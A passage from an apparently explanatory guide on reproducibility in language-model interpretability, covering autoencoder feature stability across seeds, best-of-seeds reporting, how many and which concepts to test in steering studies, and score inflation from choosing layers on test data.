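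The individual features don't recur across autoencoders, but their directions cover much the same part of the activation space in every autoencoder. This can happen when several features lie in a space with few dimensions. In a three-dimensional space, one autoencoder might learn three perpendicular axes, and another might learn a set that includes the direction midway between them. That direction has a cosine of 0.58 with each axis, so it would count as unmatched even though both sets of features span the same space.

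To test the idea, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the autoencoders reproduced the plane itself better than chance.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features span the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable ones. Any two spaces that large are bound to overlap considerably. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable features from their directions in one autoencoder and worked about as well on the others. The researchers say their results support one cause of instability but don't show that it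 accounts for every unstable feature.

Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had very few stable features, although many of their features still received plausible automatic descriptions. Reappearance across seeds therefore distinguishes the trained network from the random one here, even though the descriptions don't.

Both studies can be right. Paulo and Belrose's result shows that one autoencoder isn't enough for a team that wants a list of everything Birch-7B represents, but the unstable features matter little if the team only wants to reconstruct activations. A claim about one named feature should be reported with its own reappearance rate, and a few seeds give only a rough estimate of it. By the formula used earlier for models, a feature that reappears in four out of four further autoencoders could still be missing from up to 53% of all autoencoders trained the same way.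 A team can also pool the features that recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable autoencoder this way that reconstructed activations about as well, but they had to train several autoencoders first.

### The best of ten seeds

Even a study that runs many seeds can mislead readers if it reports only the best one. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained autoencoders on artificial data in which each concept is a cluster of points. They tested how well small groups of features could pick out one cluster, using the F1 score. F1 is higher when a group catches more of the concept's points and includes fewer others. For this test they ran ten seeds and reported the one with the highest F1.

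They disclose this and explain that their theory describes when a suitable set of features can exist, and that one good run is enough to show that training can find it. For a separate analysis of how features and concepts relate, they pooled the autoencoders from all ten seeds. Someone who plans to train a single autoencoder needs the mean across runs instead, along with how much the runs vary.

Suppose a method's F1 scores across ten seeds are 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.69, 0.71, 0.74, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.70. A baseline with scores from 0.66 to 0.78 and a mean of 0.72 has a lower best score but a higher mean. The expected best score also rises with the number of seeds. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected best is about 0.82 with five seeds, 0.85 with ten and 0.92 with 50. Comparing best scores therefore gives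 a method run with ten seeds an unfair advantage over a baseline run with one.

McCann trained a two-layer transformer with five random seeds and tested whether attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, could predict the effect of replacing each component. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. Reporting only the best seed would have made the method look moderately useful, but the mean correlation was −0.07. McCann reported all five results and switched to a more exact method.

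A paper should report every seed's score, or at least the mean, the spread and the number of runs. If it also gives the best score, it should label it as the best in the same sentence.

### Public sets of retrained models

Few teams can train their own refits, but several have published theirs.

| Set | Models | Refits of each |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT | At least five |
| PolyPythias | Five sizes of Pythia, up to 410 million parameters | Nine, plus the original |
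| Parc | Designs based on Pythia, Mamba and RWKV | Six |
| Stanford's Mistral project | GPT-style models of several sizes | Five |
| Bali and colleagues | 26 GPT-style architectures, up to 124 million parameters | 50, or five for GPT-2 small |

According to Bali and colleagues, most earlier work on sets of models retrained with different seeds looked at the models' performance or selected linguistic features. One study used five MultiBERTs to follow how linguistic information develops during training, and the PolyPythias team used probes to check whether its retrained models represented such information consistently. Parc includes Mamba and RWKV models, which aren't transformers, so researchers can also use it to compare the differences between seeds with the differences between architectures.

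All the Pythia models retrained with different seeds are far smaller than the models in most products, and McCann says his rotation result has yet to be tested on models with more than 10 billion parameters. The obvious obstacle is compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Retraining Bali and colleagues' GPT-2 small once on 9 billion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^18 operations. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22, more than 12,000 times as many.

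### What to report without retraining

A team that can't retrain Birch-7B should say that its finding comes from one training run and name the exact checkpoint. It can still vary the tool and data seeds, and should report them separately. Later checkpoints of the same run can show whether a finding lasts, but they don't count as refits because they share a starting point and most of their training data.

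The team can also repeat the experiment on a small model that has public copies trained with different seeds. If such small models don't refuse requests, the team may instead be able to test a simpler mechanism that the refusal circuit relies on. If the result fails to replicate in half of the ten copies of Pythia-410M, that would be a good reason to doubt that Birch-7B's circuit would survive retraining, though replication in all ten wouldn't show that it would.

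It also helps to state the finding in a form that could survive retraining. Head numbers won't survive, and raw directions probably won't either, given McCann's rotations. What a head does and the effect of removing it are more likely to. An accurate summary might read: "We found this feature in one training run of Birch-7B. It reappeared in eight of nine further autoencoders, which differed only in their starting weights. We have not tested a retrained model."

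### Whether instability shrinks with scale

The existing evidence is mixed. In Bali and colleagues' study, the least stable layers were even less stable in deeper models, but the deepest model had only 12 layers, and weight decay reduced the instability. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in Llama 3 8B than in Pythia-160M, but the Llama autoencoder had four times as many features, which reduces overlap by itself.

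Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison suggests the opposite trend. With 16,384 features, 3% to 22% were unstable in GPT-2, depending on the layer, compared with 0.5% to 4% in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma's activations have three times as many dimensions, so its autoencoder was smaller relative to their width. But even with 65,536 features, slightly more per dimension than in GPT-2, only about 2% were unstable in Gemma. The two models differ in data, design and depth, however, and the results can be erratic. When the autoencoder for Pythia-160M grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 but fell from 14% to 5% in layer 4. These studies also retrained only the autoencoders, so they can't show whether larger language models are themselves more reproducible.

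A proper test would train one architecture at five sizes, say from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, and retrain each at least five times. The data, optimiser and tokens per parameter would stay the same. Some retraining runs should change only the starting weights, and others only the order of the data. Researchers would need to correct the similarity scores for chance and allow for rotation. They should also train autoencoders both with a fixed number of features and with a fixed multiple of the model's width, because the two choices could give different trends.

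This would be expensive, but a large laboratory could afford it. At 20 tokens per parameter, retraining the 10-billion-parameter model five times would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than the single 7-billion-parameter run described above, and retraining the smaller sizes would add roughly a tenth. Developers now train most models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so at least one size would need a longer run. If the corrected scores rose steadily with size, researchers could put more trust in findings from a single large model. If the scores stayed flat or fell, researchers would need to treat a circuit found in one copy of a large model as cautiously as one found in a single copy of GPT-2 small.

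## How concepts are chosen and how many are needed

A finding can hold in every retrained copy of a model but only for the concepts the researchers tested. In the invented study, the team tried its new steering method on positive sentiment, refusal, past tense and truthfulness. To claim that the method works better in general, the team needs those four to be representative of the concepts it didn't test. The four are a sample of concepts that the team picked by hand, just as Alder and Birch are a sample of models.

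### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

*The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) described this mistake in psychology. Suppose an experiment compared how quickly people recognised nouns and verbs, using 20 of each. Researchers usually allowed for differences between people beyond the participants they tested, but not for differences between words beyond the 40 they used. A significant result then supported a claim about only those 40 words, but the researchers would state it as a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

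Clark's remedy was to analyse the data twice, each time with an F statistic, which is larger when a difference is more consistent. F1 averages over the words and tests whether the difference is consistent across participants. F2 averages over the participants and tests whether it is consistent across words. A statistic that allows for both kinds of variation at once can't be lower than

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2),

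so researchers can use this minimum as a cautious test.

In interpretability, models correspond to participants and concepts to words. Suppose a team compares a new steering method with an existing one in ten models on eight concepts, and gets F1 = 16 across models and F2 = 4 across concepts. The effect is consistent across models, with p = 0.003 for F1 alone. But min F′ is 64/20 = 3.2 (p ≈ 0.10), so the team can't yet claim that the new method would win on other concepts. It would miss this if it averaged over the concepts and only tested across models. Researchers now more often fit one regression that treats both models and concepts as random draws, for the same reason as in the variance formula given earlier.

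### Types of concept

A long list of concepts may include only a few types of concept. Researchers have no agreed classification, but these five types cover most of the published work.

| Type | Examples | What a steering test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Factual relations | Capitals, the language of a country | A different, specific answer |
| Grammatical properties | Plurals, past tense | A different form of the same word |
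| Sentiment and style | Hostility, double spacing | More of the property across a whole text |
| Behaviours | Refusal, talking like a pirate | A different kind of reply |
| Safety concepts | Deception, sycophancy | A change in what the model does when it matters |

A method that suits one type of concept may not suit another. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) cites a comparison by Brumley and colleagues in which one kind of steering vector was best at shifting behaviour, while function vectors did better on tasks that need a precise answer. A study that tested only behaviours would therefore have recommended a different method from one that tested only tasks with precise answers.

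### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak tested Llama 3.1 8B on 50 behaviours in five groups: personality traits, misalignment (such as deception and sycophancy), persona archetypes (such as pirates and vegans), public figures and style cues. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, combined each prompt with 20 questions, and built a difference-of-means vector from the 200 examples. They added the vector at layer 15 and collected replies to 1,000 test prompts per behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the replies showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also told the model how to behave.

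| Group | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

The style cues varied a good deal. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

The choice of concept groups would determine which method appears better. A study of only personality and misalignment would find steering ahead by 2.4 points on average. With equal numbers of concepts from all four groups in the table, prompting would lead by 13.6 points.

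Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. That is plausible, but the evidence for the ranking of groups is mixed. When they varied the strength of steering, personas and style cues had the highest peak scores, and personality traits peaked lower. Only public figures came last both in the table and in this test. The table's scores also don't reflect how much steering damaged the replies. Average relevance was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49. Because the study used one model, one layer and one judge, it gives stronger evidence that concept type matters than that any particular type is easy to steer.

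### Thirty-six datasets and seven kinds of prompt

An average over test prompts can also hide a lot of variation within one concept. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and behaviour. In one set, for example, the model chooses between $10 now and $100 in a week. For each set, he built a difference-of-means vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and tested it on 500 others. The effect on a question is the change in

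score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the answer that doesn't,

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50%, no better than chance, in the worst.

Braun then tried to improve the vectors by changing the prompts used to build them. He compared seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the filled-in answer. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no type was clearly best. Datasets that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy with the others, and for many pairs of types the correlation across datasets was above 0.8.

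This suggests that the concept influences the result more than the wording of the training prompts does. Braun also cites Tan and colleagues, who studied the same kind of data and found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard in both Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. If difficulty carries over between models, testing an easy concept in ten more models will mostly confirm that it is easy.

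Braun used the same 36 datasets as that earlier work so that he could compare results. They all consist of multiple-choice questions, so his figures might not hold for free-form replies.

The two studies also disagree about what makes a concept steerable. Braun found that steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector, relative to how much each group varied. Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). The two studies measured separation differently and tested different concepts, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

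### Predicting which concepts a vector can steer

Billa looked for a measurement that would predict success before anyone runs a steering experiment. It uses the logit lens, which takes the activations at an intermediate layer and passes them straight to the model's output stage, skipping the layers in between. This gives a ranking of possible next tokens at every depth. For N prompts with known answers, the measurement at layer ℓ is

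A(ℓ) = (prompts whose correct answer ranks first at layer ℓ) / N.

The measure requires no training. Billa took its highest value across all layers and compared it with the largest increase in the target answer's probability that a difference-of-means vector produced at any layer.

The reasoning is that a steering vector affects the answer through the same output stage. If the vector doesn't favour the target token when passed through that stage, adding it won't make the token much more likely. An ordinary probe doesn't measure whether a vector favours the target token. Billa's probes classified activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect.

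The correlation of +0.18 reported earlier (p = 0.54) came from mixed concept families, such as arithmetic, geography, sequences and analogies. The groups of examples differed in answers and wording, and they also varied widely in size. Billa built the arithmetic vector from 74 prompts with the answer "9", but the analogy vector from only three with the answer "dark".

The controlled set has 25 families, each with two answers, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and hot or cold. Each answer had about 88 prompts, made by putting about 22 items into four templates. The higher correlations, from +0.86 to +0.91, come from these families in five models. A few results for Gemma-2-2B show the range.

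| Answers | Highest logit-lens accuracy | Largest rise in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| Metal / wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| Positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| Ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Even and odd numbers are the clearest exception. The logit lens often finds the right answer, but the steering vector ranks thousands of unrelated tokens above "odd".

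The analysis covers 24 of the 25 families on Gemma and 23 on each of the other four models. Billa explains the missing families for the Pythia models, which split "mammal" and "inedible" into more than one token. Because the method needs single-token answers, the high correlations are weak evidence about politeness or deception, which can't be identified from a single word. In a separate demonstration on refusal, steering worked better at layers where harmful and harmless prompts were easier to tell apart, but that demonstration used a different measurement and only one small model.

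Part of the high correlation also comes from concepts that the logit lens barely detects and steering barely affects. Many such cases raise the correlation even if the logit lens can't rank the remaining concepts. Among families with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama. It fell to about 0.5 in Gemma and Pythia-2.8B, which had 12 and 9 families left, too few for a correlation of that size to be statistically significant.

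It is also unclear which control made the difference, because Billa changed the number of answers, the group sizes, the templates and the concepts all at once. The +0.18 correlation is imprecise. Its p-value is consistent with about 14 families, though the paper describes only five in the mixed set. With 14, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. When Billa added three of the mixed families to the 24 controlled ones on Gemma, the correlation was still 0.86. The safest lesson is that comparisons between concepts need matched prompts and group sizes, or differences in the test may be mistaken for differences between the concepts.

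As with Tan and colleagues' datasets, concepts that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard in another. The logit-lens measurement on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen predicted steering in Llama 8B with a correlation of 0.85. A team could therefore use a small model to check how much its concepts vary in difficulty before running a larger study, as long as it doesn't then drop the hard ones.

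### How many concepts an average needs

Billa's list also gives a rough idea of how much concepts vary. On Gemma-2-2B, each family's largest rise in the target's probability averaged 4.7 percentage points across the 24 families, with a standard deviation of 6.2. The median was about 2 points, and five families accounted for 71% of the total. If a team drew concepts at random from a population with the same spread, its average would have roughly these margins of error.

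| Concepts | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±7.7 |
| 10 | ±4.4 |
| 25 | ±2.6 |
| 50 | ±1.8 |
| 100 | ±1.2 |

With five concepts, the margin is larger than the average effect. The margins for five and ten concepts are the least reliable, because a few large effects dominate the data. They also apply to only one model, and a claim about several models would have a wider margin.

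Comparing types of concepts requires a larger sample. With the same spread, a team would need about 25 concepts of each type for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two types. Five types would then need about 125 concepts, well above the 50 in Bas and Novak's study.

Related concepts, like related models, add less evidence than their number suggests. Ten kinds of verb ending are more similar to one another than to sarcasm, so a team that counts them as ten independent concepts will calculate too narrow a margin of error.

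### Many concepts in few models, or the reverse

Few studies test both many concepts and many models. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests steering and concept detection on 500 concepts, but only in two sizes of Gemma 2. Prompting steered better than any of the methods that edit activations, and simple methods like difference of means detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did. With 500 concepts, these rankings are unlikely to be due to chance in which concepts were drawn. But the concepts came from labels for the features of Gemma autoencoders, so they represent only concepts found with one tool in one model family.

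In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) tested 175 concepts on four models. Their method keeps only the sign of each number in an activation. For each concept, they picked 50 tokens by hand, found the positions whose signs best separated those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, and compared the result with 100 random sets of 50 tokens. Every concept beat the random sets in every model. On Mistral they could use only 171 concepts, because its smaller vocabulary doesn't have single tokens for the other four.

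Success on every concept is less impressive because the researchers chose tokens that represent each concept clearly. Detection scored above 0.99 on isolated tokens and between 0.82 and 0.96 in running text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering results, in which the concept appeared in fluent text 60% to 77% of the time, cover only twelve concepts, so the total of 175 concepts does not support the claims about steering.

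By contrast, *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) covers 27 concepts in 17 models. Ten of the concepts are verb forms, seven concern meaning, six are other grammatical properties and four are pairs of languages. The study measures where concept directions lie relative to the weights of a model's output stage, which vary a lot from token to token along some directions and very little along others. In all 17 models, the concepts lay more in the directions with little variation than an even spread would predict. Random directions also tended to do so, but the result held in 13 models when the concepts were compared with matched random directions. The four exceptions were both Llama models, the only Mistral model and the only OLMoE model, so the result held in five of eight families.

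| Study | Concepts | Models | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 500 | 2 | 1 |
| Nalagatla and colleagues | 175 (171 on Mistral) | 4 | 4 |
| Bas and Novak | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Braun | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| Acharya and colleagues | 27, later 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Billa, controlled set | 23 or 24 | 5 | 4 |

Acharya and colleagues average over the concepts and test whether the result is consistent across models, because concepts within one model aren't independent of one another. This is a sound way to support a claim about models, but it treats the 27 concepts as fixed, which Clark objected to. The researchers partly addressed this by adding 15 categories of meaning, such as synonyms and animal sounds. The average for all 22 categories matched that for the original seven and was again below the even-spread baseline in all 17 models. They also found little difference between most types of concept,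 so not every finding depends on concept type as steering does. All their concepts are contrasts between pairs of words, and they make no claim about abstract concepts.

Whether a team should first add more concepts or more models depends on the claim. Adding concepts is often the better way to estimate how well a steering method works on average, because concepts vary so much and testing another one on a model already in memory takes little compute. A claim that some structure exists in all language models still needs more model families, even if the study has 500 concepts.

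### Concepts chosen because they worked

A team can test a fair list of concepts and still report a biased selection by dropping the cases that the model gets wrong. On sequences such as days of the week, Billa's logit lens found the right answer on 71% of all prompts at the best layer, and on 91% of the prompts that Gemma answered correctly. For geography, the same restriction raised the figure from 28% to 47%. The higher figure measures how readable an answer is when the model answers correctly, while the lower one measures how often the method works on the full set. Billa reports both, but a paper that gave only the higher figure would make the method look better than it is.

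Whole concepts can drop out of the results for the same reason, as some do under the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's 75% rule. It makes sense not to look for the circuit behind an ability the model lacks, but when only the strongest model can do a hard task, readers can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

Another way is to show only the clearest results. The five most steerable of Billa's 24 families on Gemma average 15.9 percentage points, more than three times the average for the full list. If a paper presented those five as examples, readers would expect far too much from the method, even if every number were correct. Examples are fine if the paper also explains how the researchers picked them and gives the average for the full list.

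### Whether the examples express the concept

In practice, a concept is a set of example texts, so a study can also measure the wrong thing. Examples of deception might all be longer than the honest ones, or examples of refusal might all begin with "I'm sorry". To check for this, two readers who don't know the labels could each sort a random sample of 50 texts, and the paper could report how often they agreed with the labels and with each other. If the readers can't tell which texts are deceptive, a probe that separates the deceptive texts from the honest ones has probably learned something else.

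Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that the correct answer to a question is often also the one the model is most likely to give, so a probe trained on correct and wrong answers may learn to recognise likely answers instead of correct ones. Readers could easily miss this problem. To separate the two, they trained one set of probes on pairs in which the correct answer was much more likely and another on pairs in which the wrong answer was much more likely, labelling the correct answers as correct in both sets. They did this for four Qwen and Gemma models on tests of science knowledge, social bias and safety.

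On the same new questions, the first set did better than picking the answer whose words had the highest average probability, and the second did worse. Probes trained only on wrong answers, ranked by how likely the model was to give them, still picked out correct answers better than that baseline on two of the three tests. Steering showed a similar pattern. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector built to steer the model towards correct answers steered it towards wrong ones on questions where it already tended to give them.

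The experiments cover question answering with fairly small models, so they don't show that every probe for correctness or safety detects only likelihood. But human readers would have approved both sets of training pairs, because the labels were accurate. A team that studies such concepts should also compare how likely the model is to produce the positive and negative examples, and include test cases in which the label and the likelihood disagree.

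### What to report about concepts

Researchers should fix their list of concepts before the first run and say where it came from. No complete list of concepts exists, so the practical choice is to draw at random from each type of concept in a public collection. The claim then covers that collection. If researchers choose concepts by hand, they should say so and explain why. A second list drawn by someone else would be a good test of whether their choice affected the results.

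A paper should report results for every concept in every model, at least in an appendix. Readers can then calculate the average for the type of concept they care about, or check whether a few easy concepts produced the overall figure. The paper should also explain why any concept is missing from some of the results, as in this invented record.

| Concept | Decision | Reason | When the team decided |
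|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal or bird | Dropped for Birch-7B | "Mammal" splits into two tokens | Before any runs |
| Sarcasm | Dropped for all models | Readers recognised it in only 27 of 50 examples | Before any runs |
| Refusal | Dropped for Alder-2B | The model never refuses, even without steering | After the runs |
| Past tense | Kept, with no effect | Neither method changed the replies | |

The paper should give the average both with and without the refusal concept on Alder-2B, as it would for a model excluded after the runs. The past-tense concept should stay in the average, because neither method can steer it and that failure is evidence of how well they work.

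## How choosing layers after seeing results inflates scores

In the invented study, the team scored every layer of every model and kept the best layer for each trial and method. Steering at the best layer is reasonable, but the team used the same replies to pick the layer and to measure how well steering works there, so part of the chosen layer's score is luck that won't recur on new prompts.

### The best of 32 noisy scores

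Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.80 at all 32 layers of Alder-8B, so the choice of layer makes no difference. The team scores each layer on 100 test examples. One score has a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04,

and if the 32 scores are independent, the highest will average about 0.88. The team would report 88% accuracy for a probe that gets 80% right on new examples. A larger test set helps. With 400 examples the best score averages 0.84, and with 1,600 it averages 0.82.

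The layers of a real model aren't independent. Each one adds to the running total of those before it, so neighbouring layers hold much the same information and tend to fail on the same examples. An easy set of test examples then raises all the scores together, and taking the highest adds less. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ,

expected best = true accuracy + 2.07 × standard error × √(1 − ρ),

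where 2.07 is the average highest value of 32 draws from a standard bell curve. At ρ = 0.5 the best score averages 0.86, and at ρ = 0.9 it averages 0.83.

Inflation also shrinks when one layer is much better than the rest, because that layer scores highest regardless of chance variation. It is largest when the layers are about equally good, which is when the choice of layer matters least. Correcting p-values for the number of layers doesn't remove the inflation in the score.

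A method with more settings has more chances of a lucky score. If the team also tried ten values of some other setting at each of the 32 layers, the best of the 320 scores would average about 0.91, assuming the scores are independent. A difference in the number of settings tried can therefore decide a comparison between two methods. If both methods are equally good at every setting and all the scores are independent, the chance that the new method's best score beats the baseline's best equals the new method's share of all the settings tried.

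| Settings tried for the new method | Settings tried for the baseline | Expected win rate with no real difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 50% |
| 96 | 32 | 75% |
| 32 | 1 | 97% |

The last row shows the result when researchers search every layer for their own method but run the baseline only once, at its default. Unequal searches can also affect comparisons in careful work. In a 32-layer model, Da Silva and colleagues searched 2,048 combinations of settings for function vectors but only the 32 layers for task vectors, which may partly explain why function vectors performed better.

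### The measured size in models of brain signals

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much choosing the layer on test data raises scores. Their models process EEG recordings, which are electrical signals recorded from the scalp. The figures may not carry over to language models, but the procedure of fitting a linear probe at each of several depths is the same.

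The researchers tested five public models and one of their own, each with trained and with random weights, on three datasets, for a total of 36 combinations. For each, they compared the test score of the layer that did best on the test data with that of the layer that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on validation data lowered the score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. The score is accuracy for BCI IV 2a and AUROC for the other two datasets. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

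| Dataset | What the probe predicts | Five-second test recordings | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | Whether a person has Alzheimer's disease | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a | Which of four movements a person imagines | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 | Which of two movements a person imagines | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

About three quarters of the total drop comes from APAVA, the smallest dataset. Its 159 test recordings come from only four people, and recordings of the same person resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than 159. For a test set with thousands of independent examples, a drop of about 0.01 is a better estimate than the overall average.

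The drop in score from choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data probably overstates the inflation, because part of the drop can come from choosing a worse layer. Suppose the best layer on the test data scores 0.90 there but would score 0.85 on new data, and the layer chosen on validation data scores 0.80. The measured drop is 0.10, of which 0.05 is inflation and 0.05 comes from choosing a worse layer.

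Layer choice also affected the common claim that some middle layer holds more information than the last one. The last layer is one of the candidates, so the layer that scores best on the test data can never score below it. If 12 layers were equally good, an earlier layer would beat the last one by chance 11 times in 12. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an earlier layer's apparent advantage became a deficit of more than 0.01 when Jeon and colleagues chose the layer on validation data. For one model on APAVA, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

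A real advantage remained in 11 combinations. The largest was 0.202, for the researchers' own model on Lee2019. But a copy of that model with random weights had an advantage of 0.183, so most of the advantage comes from the architecture rather than training. Choosing layers fairly therefore doesn't remove the need to compare results with a null. The researchers describe the study as exploratory because they added the validation rule after seeing their first results.

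### A steering result that survived

Some findings are large enough that the choice of layer hardly matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) examines which activations to use for building a steering vector. Researchers can record activations at the last token of a prompt that asks for some behaviour, such as replying with many emoji, or average them over a finished reply that shows the behaviour.

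One study tested steering vectors taken from the prompt and from the reply on 20 behaviours in three models. For each option, it searched over the layer to record from, the layer to steer and the steering strength, and its main results give the best score on the test questions. Steering succeeded 48% of the time with vectors from the prompt and 20% with vectors from the reply.

They then repeated the comparison over five random splits of the questions, choosing all three settings on the validation questions and scoring on the rest.

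| Model | Gain, settings chosen on the test questions | Gain, settings chosen on validation questions | Uncertainty interval for the second gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.217 | 0.198 | 0.147 to 0.249 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.287 | 0.219 to 0.354 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.305 | 0.281 | 0.208 to 0.348 |

The gains shrank by only two or three percentage points. The same search inflated the scores of both options, so much of the inflation probably cancelled out in the difference. The individual success rates are still optimistic, and Ye and colleagues warn that someone who fixed one setting in advance might get lower rates.

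The check also didn't cover tail subtraction, the study's new way of building vectors. With each method at its best settings, tail subtraction beat the usual contrast between positive and negative examples by 9 to 26 points. Gains of that size would probably survive a held-out test too, but the test would be easy to add and would settle the question.

### Fair ways to choose a layer

The standard remedy is to split the examples into three sets.

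1. Fit the probe or steering vector at every layer on the training set.
2. Score every layer on the validation set and pick the best.
3. Score that layer once on the test set and report the result.

Near-copies have to stay in the same set. If 22 items each appear in four prompt templates, all four versions of an item belong in the same set, or the test will partly measure memory of the training examples. If the team dislikes the test result and tries another layer, the test set has become a second validation set, and the team needs new examples for a fair score.

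A simpler option is to fix the relative depth in advance, for example at 0.5 in every model. This can't inflate the score because it involves no search, but the method can fail at the chosen layer, as it did at the middle layer in Billa's London and Paris experiment.

The team can also choose the depth on one set of models and test it on another. It might find that steering works best at a relative depth of 0.6 in the two Alder models, then steer Birch-7B at layer 17 of 28 without trying any other layer. This is the best test for a claim about new models because it checks whether both the method and the choice of layer carry over, which validation data from Birch can't show. If steering fails, the result is harder to interpret, since the method may work in Birch at another depth.

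Whichever rule the team uses to choose a layer, it should publish the score at every layer and mark the chosen one. Readers can then see whether nearby layers score about as well or the chosen layer is an isolated peak, which may be luck. Jeon and colleagues recommend plotting these scores alongside the curve for the same network with random weights. In their own model on Lee2019, the two curves had almost the same peak.

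### Nested selection on a small example

A three-way split wastes data when examples are scarce. Nested cross-validation tests on every example, but in each round it chooses the layer using only the examples it isn't testing on.

Suppose the team has 60 labelled reviews and three candidate layers in Birch-7B. It divides the reviews into folds A, B and C, with 20 in each. To test on fold A, it first chooses a layer using only B and C. It trains a probe at each layer on B and scores it on C, then swaps the two folds. It refits the probe at the chosen layer on B and C together and scores it on A. Then it repeats the process with B as the test fold, and again with C.

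| Test fold | Layer 8, validation | Layer 14, validation | Layer 20, validation | Chosen layer | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30/40 | 33/40 | 32/40 | 14 | 16/20 |
| B | 31/40 | 32/40 | 34/40 | 20 | 15/20 |
| C | 29/40 | 34/40 | 31/40 | 14 | 17/20 |

The nested estimate is 48 correct out of 60, or 80%.

With ordinary cross-validation, the team would have tested all three layers on every fold and reported the best total. If the totals were 45 for layer 8, 51 for layer 14 and 48 for layer 20, the team would report 85% for layer 14. The five-point difference comes entirely from fold B, where layer 14 got 18 of the 20 reviews right. The team couldn't have known to choose layer 14 for that fold without looking at its labels.

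The 80% is an estimate for the whole procedure of picking a layer and fitting a probe, not for one particular layer. To get a probe for later use, the team would repeat this procedure on all 60 reviews and report 80% as the probe's expected accuracy. It should also report that the chosen layer varied across folds.

This example takes 21 probe fits. Comparing all 28 layers of Birch-7B, with five test folds and four validation folds within each, would take 565. That still takes little compute, because the model only has to process each review once and a linear probe trains quickly. Steering takes much more compute because every candidate layer and strength needs newly generated replies, so a single validation split is usually more practical.

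### Equal tuning for every method

Choosing settings on validation data keeps lucky choices from inflating the test score, but the comparison can still be unfair. If researchers tune the new method carefully and leave the baseline at its published settings, the new method may score higher because of the tuning.

A shared default setting can suit one model and put another at a disadvantage. In a separate experiment, Jeon and colleagues trained whole models further on each task, all at one learning rate (the size of the steps in training). Choosing among three rates for each model on validation data would have raised the test score by 0.031 on average across 15 combinations of model and dataset. The change ranged from a loss of 0.019 to a gain of 0.148, though these extremes are uncertain because the results come from one seed.

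An equal budget means that each method gets the same validation data and about the same number of settings, spread over a range that suits it. The range matters because trying ten strengths that are all too weak to have any effect doesn't test a baseline fairly. A study should report how many settings it tried for each method and which one it chose in each trial.

### When validation picks a poor layer

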